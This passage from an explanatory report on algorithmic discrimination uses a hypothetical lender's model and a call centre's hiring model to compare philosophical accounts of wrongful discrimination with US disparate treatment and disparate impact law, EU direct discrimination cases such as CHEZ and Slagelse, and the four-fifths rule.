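**Unequal standing.** In *Faces of Inequality*, Moreau describes several ways in which discrimination can fail to treat people as equals. It can keep a group in a subordinate position, or deny someone a good that people need to participate fully in society. A home loan might be such a good, though a holiday loan probably isn't. Discrimination can also limit what Moreau calls *deliberative freedom*, by forcing people to treat a trait as a disadvantage whenever they decide where to live or work. The lender's refusals could have these effects without its knowledge, but Moreau's charge of negligence would not fit a lender that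 took care. Critics argue that the other failures matter only because they contribute to subordination, which would mean the account has one basic wrong, not several.

Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, also focus on a group's position in society. They ask whether an act contributes to existing racial inequality or helps undermine it, and favour norms about effects over norms about intentions.

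### Three other lenders

Now suppose that other lenders use the same model and make the same decisions, but differ in what they know or want. One chose the model to hide a motive, one never checked for a disparity, and one discovered the disparity and carried on. These philosophers do not discuss the example, but their accounts suggest the following verdicts:

| Account | Took care but unaware | Hides a motive | Never checks | Learns and carries on |
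|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrespect (Eidelson) | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong if it neglects B's interests in particular | Wrong if it gives B's interests less weight |
| Demeaning meaning (Hellman) | Depends on what refusal by district expresses | Same | Same | Possibly worse, once the disparity is public |
| Harm (Lippert-Rasmussen) | Wrong if it leaves B worse off | Same | Same | Same |
| Unequal standing (Moreau) | Possibly wrong, but not negligent | Wrong | Wrong, as negligence | Wrong unless it has a good enough justification |

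Suppose a lender secretly does not want members of B as customers. It knows that a model built to maximize repayment will refuse most of them, and it chooses that objective for this reason. Even a sceptic who thinks discrimination requires an intention can say that this lender discriminates, because its managers had membership in B in mind.

Thomsen separates the managers' choice from the policy they chose. In one example, an employer wants to avoid hiring women, so he favours applicants from certain schools and with certain hobbies. His ideas about what women study and enjoy are badly out of date, so the policy doesn't disadvantage women. He discriminates directly in choosing the policy, but the policy does not discriminate. A better-informed employer with the same aim would discriminate directly in his choice and indirectly through the policy. The hostile lender discriminates in both ways,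 while the unaware lender discriminates at most indirectly, through the policy.

On a harm account, the hostile lender's refusals are no worse than the unaware lender's, since the same people lose their loans. Lippert-Rasmussen could say that the hostile lender's managers have worse characters. This fits a principle T. M. Scanlon has defended, that a person's motives usually affect how much blame or praise he deserves, not whether his act is permissible. For example, rescuing a drowning man in the hope of a reward is still permissible. Alexander came to think that this principle defeats the disrespect account. Scanlon, however, treats discrimination as an exception, because an employer who may fire people for many reasons may not fire them because they are women.

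**The lender that never checks** has no hostile motive either, but it could have discovered the disparity by looking up who lives in each district. On Eidelson's account, it seems to have failed to show respect, since respect includes trying to learn people's interests. The lender might answer that it ignored everyone's interests equally, but that defence fails if it would have investigated complaints from members of A. If it would have ignored those too, it was callous towards all its applicants, and it is less clear that it discriminated against B.

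Moreau can object that the lender put its own interests above those of the people it refused, so she doesn't need to compare how it treats the two groups. How negligent the lender was depends on how easily it could have checked for a disparity and how likely one was. Ignorance was a better excuse before researchers found disparities in ordinary commercial systems such as the hospital software.

A lender that learns of the disparity and keeps using the model is aware of group membership, but may still not treat it as a reason for refusing anyone. On the motivational reading, that lender is no more a discriminator than before, unless it keeps the model partly because it is glad to have fewer customers from B. This result is uncomfortable for the sceptic because the lender now knowingly does what it previously did by accident.

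Eidelson's account of respect gives a more plausible answer, which depends on how the lender weighs what it has learned. If the lender would have changed the model had most of the refused applicants belonged to A, it is giving B's interests less weight than A's. Eidelson adds in his 2021 article that a company that adapts to an injustice and profits from it may reasonably seem to accept that injustice, especially if it could foresee this interpretation and still went ahead. Applicants can judge the lender only by its conduct, even though it might deplore the causes of the disparity.

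Continuing to use the model may also be justified. Lending to everyone in South would reduce the lender's expected profit by $3 for each of the 1,000 people it now refuses. A lender that has never made this calculation can hardly claim to have given those people's interests equal weight. But if it has made the calculation, and has good evidence that defaults would leave the new borrowers worse off than they would be without a loan, even Eidelson's concern about patterned inequality could favour keeping the model.

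## Law that asks why a person was treated worse

To decide whether the unaware lender discriminates, a court has to apply the test that legislators or earlier judges laid down. Under the American test about reasons, the outcome usually depends on what people at the lender were trying to do, while under the European one it can depend on the criterion they used, whatever their purpose.

### Purpose in American law

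The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection of the laws binds public bodies, including courts that use risk scores, but not private companies. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. challenged a written test of verbal ability that Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court upheld the test, ruling that a racial disparity can be evidence of discrimination, but that a practice is unconstitutional only if it has a discriminatory purpose. The justices feared that any other rule would cast doubt on many taxes, welfare programmes and licensing laws, which often burden poorer groups more.

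The Supreme Court defined discriminatory purpose in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the case about the hiring preference for veterans. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score on one civil service examination but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. Legislators must have known that the preference would keep many women out of good jobs, but the Court held that this knowledge did not make their purpose discriminatory. Decision-makers have a discriminatory purpose only if they "selected or reaffirmed" a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, and not merely "in spite of" it.

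Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 extends the prohibition to private employers, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act extends it to private lenders. Disparate treatment under these statutes also requires intent, but not hostility. Los Angeles once made its female employees pay about 15 per cent more than men into a pension fund, because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that this was sex discrimination, although the statistics were accurate. Anyone who writes a rule that names a protected characteristic intends to treat people differently because of it. Intent is much harder to establish when the rule names something else, such as a district.

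### A blinded model, a chosen proxy and an audit

The unaware lender has not committed disparate treatment, because nobody on its staff chose district as a feature in order to refuse members of B. This is true in both the group version and the district version, since the lender's purpose is the same. Weerts and colleagues observe that most scholars have assumed that leaving protected characteristics out of a model is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless someone picked the other features to disadvantage a group.

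Claimants can try to prove intent indirectly. A rejected applicant can raise a suspicion of discrimination by showing, among other things, that she was qualified. The company must then give a neutral reason, and she can win by showing that this reason is a pretext. A low score from a blinded model is a neutral reason, and it is not a pretext if the company honestly relied on it.

A lender's position is different if it picks a neutral feature in order to keep out members of B. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that firing a worker because his pension was about to vest is not in itself age discrimination, even though pension status often goes with age. But it left open the possibility that an employer discriminates by age if it targets such workers because it assumes they are older. The lender seems to target members of B in the same way.

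Proving the hostile lender's purpose would still be difficult. Judges look at the history of a decision, departures from normal procedure and what people said at the time. For a model, this evidence might include e-mails or records of features that engineers tried and dropped. In constitutional cases, a defendant can still escape liability by showing that it would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. A public lender could argue that any lender trying to maximize repayment would have chosen the same model. Under Title VII, by contrast, employers are liable if a protected characteristic was a motivating factor, and showing that they would have made the same decision anyway only limits what the claimant can recover.

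A lender that keeps its model after an audit reveals a disparity has "reaffirmed" its choice, in *Feeney*'s word, but has done so in spite of the disparity. Knowing about the disparity does not by itself make the lender's choice disparate treatment. The Court accepted that a judge may infer a wish to harm a group when the harm is inevitable, but it thought the aim of rewarding veterans explained the Massachusetts law well enough. The inference against the lender would be stronger if the auditor had also offered a model with the same profit and half the disparity, and the managers had refused it without giving a reason.

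American law can also prevent a lender from correcting a model. In the audit of online loans described earlier, a model that excluded gender disadvantaged women by accident. This was not disparate treatment, but using gender to remove the disadvantage would have been.

### Grounds in European law

EU law prohibits treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation "on grounds of" a protected characteristic. A claimant doesn't have to prove intent or blame. The defendant also has fewer defences than it would against a claim about the effects of a neutral rule, which can be objectively justified. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) describes the exceptions for direct discrimination as narrow. They include genuine job requirements and some differences of treatment by age. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled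 against using sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

Kelly-Lyth distinguishes two ways a characteristic can be the ground of a decision. Direct discrimination is *inherent* if the criterion is inseparable from the characteristic, whatever the decision-maker's reasons for using it. It is *subjective* if the characteristic influenced the decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not. Jack's unconscious bias against Jamal would count as subjective discrimination.

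### Criteria inseparable from a characteristic

Pregnancy is the standard example of an inseparable criterion. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire a pregnant woman because its insurer would not cover the cost of her absence. The CJEU held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. The centre's financial motive and the absence of male applicants made no difference. The US Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in 1976, when it allowed an employer to exclude pregnancy from a disability insurance plan. Congress reversed that result for employment in 1978.

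American courts now treat some criteria as inseparable from a protected characteristic. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay treats that person worse because of sex. It added that an employer who rejects everyone who ticks a box marked "black or Catholic" breaks the law even if it deliberately avoids learning which word applies to each applicant. Blinding therefore cannot protect a company whose criterion refers to the characteristic by definition, but a district does not refer to group B in that way.

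British judges have a stricter test for inseparability, which they trace to *James v Eastleigh* (1990). A council let people of state pension age swim free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a 61-year-old man had to pay but a woman of the same age did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated directly by sex. Later judges have required an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. The criterion need not disadvantage everyone with that characteristic. In *James*, for example, men over 65 swam free.

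The CJEU has been less consistent. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer who bans all visible signs of belief does not discriminate directly by religion, but that one who bans only large, conspicuous signs may do so, because some religions require head coverings. Weerts and colleagues point out that wearing a large sign does not correspond exactly to religion, since a person might also wear one for political reasons. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), however, the court found no direct discrimination when a Danish credit company asked for extra proof of identity from customers born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, because a country can contain several ethnic groups and country of birth alone does not establish which one a person belongs to.

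### The electricity meters in *CHEZ*

The European case most like the lender example concerned electricity meters. The company CHEZ usually installed meters in Bulgaria at about eye level, but in a district where most residents were Roma it put them six or seven metres up, supposedly to prevent tampering. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma complained that she couldn't read her meter. In 2015 the CJEU held that she could bring a claim because a practice that might be based on her neighbours' ethnic origin had harmed her too. *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin* (Math, 2026) summarizes the judgment as saying that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained it "for reasons relating to the ethnic origin" of most residents.

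The lender also treats everyone worse in a district where most people belong to one group. If "reasons" means what its staff were thinking, the lender has not discriminated directly in either version. But the word could also mean whatever explains why the model relies on district. In the group version, the model does so because most people in South belong to B, and in the district version because an employer there has been cutting jobs. People had decided where to hang the meters, so the CJEU did not have to choose between these readings.

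The burden of proof could matter as much as the definition. Once a claimant in the EU has established facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it. According to Math, CHEZ had to show that its practice was in no way based on the fact that most residents were Roma. The lender's records fit both versions equally well, so without data on group membership the lender could not show that district predicts repayment within each group. On the broader reading of "reasons", it might therefore lose even if the district version were true. But the claimant would first have to establish facts that suggest discrimination. Statements by CHEZ that suggested ethnic stereotypes could help to do this in its case, but the lender has made no such statements.

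### The argument that some models discriminate directly

*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) argues that some algorithms in common use might discriminate directly. Most European scholars had treated biased algorithms as a problem of indirect discrimination. The classification matters because an organisation that discriminates directly usually cannot defend itself by showing that its system is accurate or useful.

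Their argument covers both inherent and subjective discrimination. Suppose a hiring model gives applicants a lower score if they attended a girls' school. Kelly-Lyth compares this with an employer whose paper form deducts five points for the same reason. The employer would be liable regardless of what the clerk adding up the points was thinking, and she argues that the employer should also be liable when software does the scoring.

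The subjective argument applies to models that learn from biased people. If recruiters have favoured men, a model trained on their choices may learn to prefer traits more common among men. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth regard this as equivalent to a recruiter's unconscious bias. By this reasoning, the program at St George's Hospital Medical School discriminated directly when it reproduced the staff's choices.

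Weerts and colleagues, who include Binns, Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl, turned the inherent argument into two conditions:

- *Proxy capacity*: a feature, or a combination of features, has an inextricable link with a protected characteristic.
- *Proxy use*: the model uses that feature or combination in a way that leads to less favourable treatment.

They argue that direct discrimination requires a deterministic link between the criterion and the protected characteristic, while a statistical link is enough for indirect discrimination. Judges often ask whether the criterion would have applied to the claimant "but for" the characteristic. The man at the swimming pool would have reached pension age but for his sex. The link can also hold for only part of a group. In a country without same-sex marriage, a credit model that penalizes unmarried people has an inextricable link with sexual orientation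 for gay applicants, even though many straight people are also unmarried.

A combination of features can meet the condition even when no single feature does. Suppose a boys' school began to admit girls in a certain year. Knowing that someone attended the school reveals their sex only if they are also known to be above a certain age. Precise location data could provide many such combinations. An advertising system that maximizes clicks might respond to visits to men's or women's toilets, or to a place of worship, even if no one has labelled those places.

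Weerts and colleagues tested the first condition on the US census records discussed earlier. Of 19,716 people listed as "Husband", only one was female. They consider this category almost certainly inseparable from sex, because a husband would be listed differently if he were a woman. All 23 people born in Laos were in the category "Asian-Pacific Islander", but the researchers doubt that a court would accept this link. The number is small, and in *Jyske Finans* the EU Court of Justice rejected the assumption that people from one country share an ethnic origin. A perfect correlation in the data may therefore fail the legal test.

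The second condition is that the feature had a significant influence on the outcome. It need not be the main cause, but it must be more than part of the background. In one British case, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would not have been dismissed but for her sex. The tribunal held that the reason was the end of the relationship. An auditor can test a simple feature's influence by changing it and seeing whether the score changes. This is much harder for a combination of features, such as the pixels that reveal skin colour in a photograph.

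### What the argument implies for the two lenders

The lender's model clearly meets the condition of proxy use, since district decides every application. It probably fails the condition of proxy capacity, because each district contains members of both groups, so belonging to B does not determine where someone lives. Both answers are the same in the two versions, because the test Weerts and colleagues use depends on how a feature relates to the protected characteristic and to the model's output, not on whether or why the feature predicts repayment.

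The result could change if judges accepted a weaker link between a criterion and a characteristic. Kelly-Lyth cites a report by Gerards and Xenidis, who found that the CJEU has not settled whether the two must overlap almost completely or whether 80 or 90 per cent is enough. Of the 1,000 people the lender refuses, 800 belong to B. Under an 80 per cent rule, the lender's use of district would therefore be direct discrimination, and the lender could not try to justify it.

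The subjective argument depends on how the lender got its data. It does not apply to the example as it stands, because the model learned from repayments and not from the choices of biased staff. But if loan officers had given members of A extra time to pay and immediately recorded members of B as in default, this could have produced the ten-point gap in the group version. The model would then have learned the officers' bias, and the case would be much more like St George's.

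Separating bias from merit is often harder than this. In Kelly-Lyth's example, a model finds that salespeople who speak slowly and use active verbs sell more. If they sell more only because clients prefer men, and men more often speak this way, the model is in effect predicting sex. EU law does not let an employer treat women worse because clients want it to. But slow speech might also help clients understand the product, and an employer could not tell from sales figures alone which explanation is right. Weerts and colleagues set subjective discrimination aside, partly because judges have developed it intuitively and have no clear test that could apply to a machine.

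Other lawyers would reject the approach from the start. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose that someone discriminates directly only if they treat a person adversely and regard that person's protected characteristic as a reason to do so. This test is close to the motivational reading of "because of", and under it the lender's discrimination would be indirect at most in both versions. But the test is hard to reconcile with *James*, because the council didn't regard anyone's sex as a reason to charge them.

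The requirement of a deterministic link is uncertain. Weerts and colleagues inferred it from case outcomes and acknowledge that no court has stated it. Their conditions identify only the clearest claims, so a developer whose model passes both tests could still be liable for another kind of direct discrimination.

### Denmark's "non-Western" criterion

In December 2025 the CJEU returned to direct discrimination by area in a case usually called *Slagelse*. The disputed criterion came from a Danish law on public housing, not an algorithm, and the legislators' reasons for it were on record.

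The law applies to housing areas that meet at least two of four criteria concerning employment, education, crime and income. Such an area becomes a "transformation area" if, for five years, more than half of its residents have also been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". It must reduce public family housing to 40 per cent of its homes by 2030, for example by selling or demolishing buildings. Areas with the same social problems but no non-Western majority have no such duty. Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen who had lost or might lose their homes went to court.

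Denmark argued that the category depended only on birth and citizenship, as in *Jyske Finans*, and that it covered 88 per cent of the world's population, who share no ethnicity. The CJEU repeated that country of birth is not enough on its own to establish ethnic origin. But the Danish category also depended on the parents' birthplaces and citizenship and on which countries Denmark considered Western, and the CJEU accepted that a criterion covering several ethnic origins can still be inseparable from ethnic origin. As in *CHEZ*, neighbours from outside the targeted group could also be victims. A greater risk of losing one's home was enough to count as less favourable treatment.

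The CJEU (2025) ruled that the law discriminates directly if legislators based it on the ethnic origin of most residents in these areas and it treats everyone there worse than residents of comparable areas. The CJEU left both findings to the Danish court. According to its press release on the judgment, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the law's preparatory documents may help show what it was based on. The Danish court must also decide whether the official labels for these areas are stigmatizing. If it finds no direct discrimination, it must consider indirect discrimination.

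Commentators disagree about how much the CJEU left open. De Vries and Ganty (2026), in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, think its guidance leaves almost no room to deny direct discrimination. They find its further discussion of indirect discrimination confusing, since the criterion was plainly not neutral. *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* suggests a reason for that discussion. The CJEU seems at times to be assessing the plans for individual estates instead of the law the Danish court had asked about, and the European Commission had pointed out that those plans did not select tenants by origin.

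De Vries and Ganty also criticize the rule that one factor can never establish ethnic origin. People often discriminate by a single marker, such as a surname or skin colour, and governments could exploit the rule by choosing one formally neutral criterion. The rule would also make a model that combined country of birth with language and parents' citizenship easier to challenge than one that relied on country of birth alone, even if the simpler model refused more people from the same ethnic group.

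In *When Context Disappears*, Atalay (2026) objects that the CJEU treated stigma and the loss of homes as separate harms, even though Danish politicians had used the stigma to justify selling off public housing. She also fears that accepting "integration" as a legitimate aim will let other governments use housing policy against minorities.

In November 2026 Denmark's Supreme Court ruled on a separate dispute, about the Nøjsomhed estate in Helsingør. The housing association there had told tenants of seven stairwells to leave, as part of a plan to get the estate off the government's list. The court found no direct discrimination and not enough information to establish indirect discrimination (B.T., *Højesteret*, 2026). It also noted that the association had no data on its tenants' nationality or ethnicity, a point that a spokesman for a tenants' movement criticized (Larsen, *Almen Modstand*,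 2026). A lender with a blinded model could say the same about its applicants. Under *Slagelse*, this lack of data matters less when the complaint is about the criterion itself, because whoever wrote the criterion may have based it on ethnicity even if the people applying it don't know anyone's origin.

### What each doctrine can reach

For the lender and similar cases, the doctrines have these likely results:

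| Situation | US disparate treatment | EU direct discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the protected characteristic itself | Yes | Yes |
| The model uses an inseparable feature, such as pregnancy | Yes, in employment | Yes |
| Managers choose a neutral feature in order to exclude a group | Yes, if a claimant can prove it | Yes |
| The model learns from biased human decisions | No, unless someone intended the result | Arguable |
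| District, group version | No | Probably not, though *CHEZ* leaves room for argument |
| District, district version | No | No, if the lender can show which version is true |
| The lender keeps its model after an audit | No, without evidence of purpose | Knowledge alone probably changes nothing |

American law that asks why a person was treated worse therefore covers very little of the discrimination that an optimizer produces by itself. It mainly applies to people who put a protected characteristic into a system or use the system to hide a motive. So the claims that went forward in 2024 in *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American suit over hiring software, concerned the software's effects.

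European law covers more cases, but most of the documented disparities would still be hard to classify as direct discrimination. The hospital software predicted future cost, which is not inextricably linked to race, and fewer women saw the careers advertisement because showing ads to women cost more. A claimant would have a better case against an advertising system that uses people's sex to help determine who sees a job ad, as Meta has acknowledged its algorithm can.

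Language models that prefer younger applicants are also promising targets for a direct discrimination claim. Practically everyone who graduated in 1985 is now over 50, so a model that marks applicants down for that date is using a criterion that corresponds almost exactly to age. But EU law allows employers to justify direct discrimination more readily for age than for any other characteristic.

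## The US test of effects: disparate impact and business necessity

A claimant in the United States who cannot prove a discriminatory purpose can sometimes bring a disparate impact claim instead. The Supreme Court and Congress developed the doctrine mainly in employment law. Since April 2025 the federal government has been trying to dismantle it.

### From *Griggs* to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

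Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, once employed Black workers only in its lowest-paid department. It dropped that policy in 1965, when Title VII took effect, but anyone who wanted a better job had to have a high-school education or pass general intelligence tests. About 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. White employees hired before these requirements existed did the same jobs well without meeting them. The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate.

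In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company. It held that Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer could keep a requirement that excluded Black applicants at a higher rate only if business necessity justified it, and Duke Power had not shown that its requirements were related to job performance.

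The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989). At an Alaskan salmon company, most workers on the canning lines were nonwhite and most workers in other jobs were white. The Court held that this contrast did not by itself establish disparate impact, and that claimants had to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. It also made the defence easier by requiring employers only to produce some evidence of a business justification, which claimants then had to persuade the court to reject.

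Congress kept the requirement to identify a practice but reversed the change to the defence. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote disparate impact into Title VII, with three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
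3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative practice with a smaller disparity.

The Act does not define "job related" or "business necessity". In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel accepts the three steps but makes each much harder for claimants than it had been under the approach of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

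### The four-fifths rule

Suppose a call centre uses a model to predict which applicants will stay for at least a year. The model recommends 300 of the 500 applicants from group A and 210 of the 500 from group B. The selection rates are 60 and 42 per cent, a ratio of 0.7.

Under the *four-fifths rule*, regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a disparate impact, and the call centre's model is below that threshold. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978.

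The rule is only a rough guide. If ten people from each group had applied and the model had recommended six from one and four from the other, the ratio would be even lower, but chance could easily explain the difference. If 100,000 had applied from each group and the rates were 60 and 58 per cent, the ratio would be 0.97, yet chance would almost never produce such a gap. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance.

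The result also depends on comparing acceptance rates rather than rejection rates. A model that accepts 95 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B passes with a ratio of 0.84, though it rejects members of group B four times as often.

### One feature or the whole model

The call centre's applicants must still identify the "particular" practice that caused the disparity. They could point to a single feature, such as commuting distance, or to the model as a whole.

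If the model uses only a few unrelated features, an analyst can remove one, retrain the model and see how much the disparity shrinks. But features can substitute for each other, as district and mobile network did for the lender. If the call centre's model has both commuting distance and previous employers' addresses, removing either one might change little. The analyst would then find no single feature that seems to cause the disparity, even though the model as a whole does.

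Under the 1991 Act, a court may treat a decision-making process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". An explanatory memorandum that senators placed on record gave the example of the height and weight requirements in *Dothard*, which were both meant to measure strength. A trained model seems to fit this rule even better, because the effect of one feature often depends on the values of others. The employer also rejected people for their scores, not for their answers to any one question.

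Treating the model as a single practice makes causation easier for claimants to prove, but it also lets the employer defend a useless and harmful feature by pointing to the accuracy of the whole model. A claimant could then challenge that feature only by proposing a model without it as an alternative.

A balanced workforce would not be a legal defence for the call centre. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer cannot excuse a test with a disparate impact by promoting enough people from the affected group later in the process, because the people the test excluded have still lost their chance.

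The Office of Legal Counsel stresses that the practice itself, and not "external factors", must have caused the disparity. Under *Griggs*, however, an outside cause of a group difference is not always a defence. Duke Power did not cause the difference in schooling between Black and white men, but its requirement turned that difference into unequal access to jobs, and this was enough. The same reasoning would apply if the call centre argued that landlords are to blame for members of B living further away.

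### Whether accuracy is enough

Barocas and Selbst worry in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that a predictive model can meet the business-necessity defence too easily. An employer that uses an ordinary aptitude test has to find out whether people with high scores do better work. Training a machine learning model already produces such evidence, because it consists of finding whatever predicts the target. If the target is legitimate and the model predicts it, the employer seems to have its defence, even if the model works partly by inferring group membership.

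The Uniform Guidelines recognize three ways to *validate* a selection procedure, that is, to show that it suits the job. *Criterion-related validity* means that the procedure predicts important elements of work behaviour. *Content validity* means that it is a fair sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist. *Construct validity* means that it measures a trait that matters for the job, such as patience. Predictive accuracy is most directly relevant to criterion-related validity.

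Some people read the defence more strictly and consider what the model predicts accurately. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that a screening device must measure what the job requires, and that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons nobody can adequately explain. In 2021 the EEOC won relief for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully.

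The call centre's target could fail this stricter test. Suppose members of B leave sooner because supervisors treat them badly. A model could accurately predict these departures, and the call centre would then be rejecting applicants because of its own supervisors' conduct. The Supreme Court showed a similar concern in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), when it rejected a validation study that compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of their staff, which were so vague that nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. The call centre's records also cover only people it hired, so the model may be less accurate for everyone else.

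But these replies do not fully answer Barocas and Selbst. They give courts a reason to reject a poor target or poor data, while a model that predicts a good target from good data would still pass. It might pass even in cases like the group version of the lending example, where district predicts repayment only because it reveals group membership. A strict judge could refuse to count that accuracy, although the statute doesn't say to. Title VII does not let an employer defend intentional discrimination as a business necessity, and it would be odd to accept the same prediction when it comes from a substitute for group membership.

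The Office of Legal Counsel would require much less of employers. In its view, a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and is unlawful only if it has no plausible connection with the job. This goes beyond what Barocas and Selbst feared, because the call centre might not need to show that its model was accurate at all.

The Office argues for a lenient standard partly on the ground that the burden of documenting validity tempts employers to avoid disparities by making decisions based on race. The Uniform Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for criterion-related validity alone. The Office also relies on a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Supreme Court said that defendants must have leeway to explain the valid interests their policies serve.

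Its reading is hard to reconcile with employment law. The requirements it presumes to be job-related include high-school graduation, one of the two that the Court struck down in *Griggs*. Congress also stated in the 1991 Act that it meant to codify business necessity as the Court had understood it in *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*.

Even the low bar is hard to apply to machine learning. An employer can easily explain why an aptitude test might matter, but a model may lower applicants' scores for something like their web browser. If the only explanation is that browser choice correlated with job performance in past data, a court would have to decide whether correlation alone makes a practice "plausibly" job-related.

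### Who can find a less discriminatory alternative

Suppose that the call centre's model does meet the defence. An expert for the rejected applicants then trains a version that excludes commuting distance and recommends the same number of people:

| Model | A recommended | B recommended | Ratio | Recommended workers who stay a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 75% |
| Alternative | 55% | 47% | 0.85 | 74% |

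The alternative halves the gap, and the one-point fall in retention could be due to chance. Whether the applicants win depends on how good an alternative has to be. The Office of Legal Counsel says that it must be equally effective, taking account of cost and other burdens, and that a claimant should lose if its equal effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". On that standard, the one-point fall might be enough for the applicants to lose.

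The Office adds the words "equally effective" in square brackets when it quotes the statute, which does not contain them. It takes the standard from *Wards Cove* and from a 1988 opinion that only some of the justices joined. But Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. Earlier decisions did require an alternative to serve the employer's legitimate interests, so one could still argue about whether 74 per cent serves them well enough.

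A rejected applicant would struggle to produce such a table. The expert needed the model or its training data, records of who stayed, and each applicant's group. The developer may have most of this and can train and compare many versions of the model, but the claimant has the burden of proof. Claimants can usually demand an employer's records only after a judge lets the case proceed, but the Office wants them to identify the practice and plausibly allege causation before then.

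The data may also become scarcer. EEOC (2026) has proposed to stop collecting the reports in which private employers with at least 100 staff must give their employees' sex and race by type of job. The agency estimates that these reports cost employers $273 million a year. They cover only employees, so they can't show how a model treated the applicants it rejected. A separate plan could matter more, because it would end the Uniform Guidelines' requirement to keep records for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity.

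### *Ricci* and the conflict with equal treatment

An employer that replaces a model because of a racial disparity has considered race, which the rules on disparate treatment generally forbid. The Supreme Court faced this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, had given firefighters exams for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 58 per cent of white candidates passed, compared with 32 per cent of Black and 20 per cent of Hispanic candidates. No Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim, and mostly white firefighters who had passed sued.

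The Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose a disparate impact case. Pass rates far below the four-fifths line did not meet that standard, because the majority thought the exams were job-related and saw no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative. The dissenting justices thought the city had good reason to doubt that a largely written exam would identify good commanders, especially when other cities used different methods.

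Critics of disparate impact argue that the doctrine makes employers do what New Haven did. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that it puts "a racial thumb on the scales", and that if government may not discriminate by race, it may not require employers to do so either. Almost any job requirement affects some group more than others, so the pressure is widespread. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. She has never had to pay. If the business necessity defence is also unpredictable, a cautious employer may decide it is safest to balance its numbers across groups.

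Defenders reply that the law requires employers to justify their requirements, not to balance the numbers they hire from each group. An employer can keep a test that measures what the job needs, however large the disparity, unless it refuses a suitable alternative. Burrows adds that the law protects people of every race and sex against unjustified barriers. Dropping a pointless requirement also differs from choosing people by race. If the call centre stops counting commuting distance, members of A with long commutes benefit too.

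Both arguments have merit, and timing helps to reconcile them. The New Haven firefighters had studied for an exam under announced rules, and the city discarded the results after seeing who had passed. The majority in *Ricci* said that an employer designing a test may consider how to give people of all races a fair opportunity. A developer who compares two models before anyone has applied seems to be doing what the majority allowed, while one who replaces a model after seeing this year's scores is closer to New Haven's position. The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so a lawful alternative has to apply the same rule to everyone.

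The Office of Legal Counsel says that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, but that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity can also be evidence of discrimination. An employer that is offered an equally good model with a smaller disparity than its current one would thus risk one kind of claim if it switched because of the disparity and another if it refused to switch.

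### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability. The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using the theory in their own enforcement.

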